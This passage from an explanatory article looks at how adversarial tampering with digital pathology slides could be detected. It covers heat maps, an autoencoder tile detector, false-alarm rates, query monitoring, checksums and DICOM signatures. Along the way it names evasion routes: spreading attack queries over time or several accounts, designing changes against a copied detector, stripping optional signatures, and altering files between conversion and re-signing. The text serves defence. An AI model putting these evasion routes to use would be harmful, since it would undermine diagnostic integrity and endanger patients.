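Wang and colleagues also attacked a transformer, but with much stronger noise. The maps followed recognisable structures on clean tiles of fat, lymphocytes and normal colon lining, but under attack the highlights scattered across the tile. This scattering is probably the easiest to recognise of the changes the three teams describe.

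All three teams could compare the attacked map with the clean one, but a reviewer would not have the clean map. None of the teams reports asking pathologists to recognise an attacked map, and the pathologist in the 20-tile test judged only the tissue. The evidence from ordinary AI errors is discouraging, because the larynx and radiography studies both provided heat maps and some readers still followed the AI when it was wrong.

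Maps of whole slides show less detail. The viewer in the larynx study coloured entire tiles, so a shift in the model's focus within one tile would be invisible. Attention hijacking, in which one altered tile dominates the result, could appear as a single bright square. But an unaltered slide can look the same, because the model's attention sometimes settles on one tile anyway. The pathologist would still know where to look, which could help her find a garish patch but not faint noise.

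### Software that flags odd tiles

Software can inspect every tile, including the many that a pathologist never views closely. *Practical Attack and Defense Methods for Integrity of Deep Neural Networks* (Aukeala, 2024), a master's thesis commissioned by the pathology software company Aiforia, describes a detector built from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Aukeala trained the network on 14,000 unaltered tiles of breast tissue, so it should rebuild ordinary tissue well and unfamiliar details badly. The software flags a tile if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

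Aukeala then changed five pixels in each of 100 tiles, attacking the same IBM mitosis detector as Korpihalkola and colleagues. The software flagged 94 of the 100 altered tiles, but also 29 of the 100 unaltered ones. The average reconstruction error (the mean squared difference between original and rebuilt pixel values) rose from 0.00048 to 0.00081.

These figures allow a rough estimate for other attacks, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the change. One yellow pixel on the purple in the earlier example would add about 0.0001 to the error, less than the typical variation among clean tiles. Noise of 4 steps across the whole tile would add about 0.00025, enough to push an average tile over the threshold of 0.00055. The software might therefore detect noise that no pathologist could see, but Aukeala tested only the five-pixel changes.

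A detector's false alarms add up across a whole slide. If it wrongly flags a share p of clean tiles, it raises N × p false alarms on average on a clean slide of N tiles. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − p)ᴺ. The table applies this to a slide of 10,000 tiles.

| Clean tiles wrongly flagged | False alarms per clean slide | Clean slides with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|
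| 29% (Aukeala) | 2,900 | practically none |
| 1.31% (Wang and colleagues) | 131 | practically none |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01 | 99% |

A detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean tiles would still flag nearly every slide. If, hypothetically, one slide in 1,000 contained a single altered tile, the detector would flag about 10,000 clean tiles for each altered one.

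Ten flagged tiles are few enough for a pathologist to look at, though, so she would notice a garish patch wherever it was. If the change were faint noise, she would see what looked like ordinary tissue and probably dismiss the flag as another false alarm.

Aukeala warns that the detection network generalises poorly and needs retraining whenever a new scanner or new software noticeably changes the images. An attacker with a copy of the detector might also be able to design a change it would miss.

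The search for the five pixels can also leave a trace. Aukeala's program sent the mitosis detector an average of 742 requests per tile, in about 14 seconds, to make it miss a mitosis, and nearly 12,000 to make it report a false one. Network monitoring could flag such a burst, but an attacker could make the requests harder to spot by spreading them over time or several accounts, and would not need to send any with a private copy of the model.

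### Checksums and signatures

A laboratory can check whether a slide file has changed by comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from all of the file's bytes, with one recorded earlier. With SHA-256, a common method, the code is 256 bits long, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of the code's bits. The check therefore detects one altered pixel in 3.6 billion as reliably as it detects a garish square. The pathologist would see a warning that the file had changed, but the warning would not show where, or whether the cause was tampering or a damaged copy.

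An insider who can alter a slide may also be able to replace its checksum. Digital signatures make this much harder. The scanner signs the checksum with a secret key, and other software verifies the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, an attacker cannot produce a valid signature for the altered slide.

The DICOM standard allows a file to carry digital signatures, including one from the device that created the image and one from a person who approved it. Signatures are optional, so an attacker could avoid this check by removing them unless the laboratory rejects unsigned slides.

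Laboratories also change files for legitimate reasons, such as converting a slide to another format, as Mayer and colleagues did. Conversion changes the stored data, so the converted file needs a new signature. If someone alters the slide after the software checks the old signature but before it adds the new one, the altered file will carry a valid signature. The laboratory also has to verify the pyramid level the AI uses, as well as those the pathologist views.

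A signature cannot reveal tampering before signing, for example by someone who controls the scanner's software. It also cannot reveal changes made after software has opened the file, because the stored slide is still intact and its signature valid. To catch these later changes, a laboratory could run the same model on the signed file on a separate, trusted computer. If the tampering happened only on the first computer, the second run would use the unaltered pixels, and a different result would show that something was wrong.
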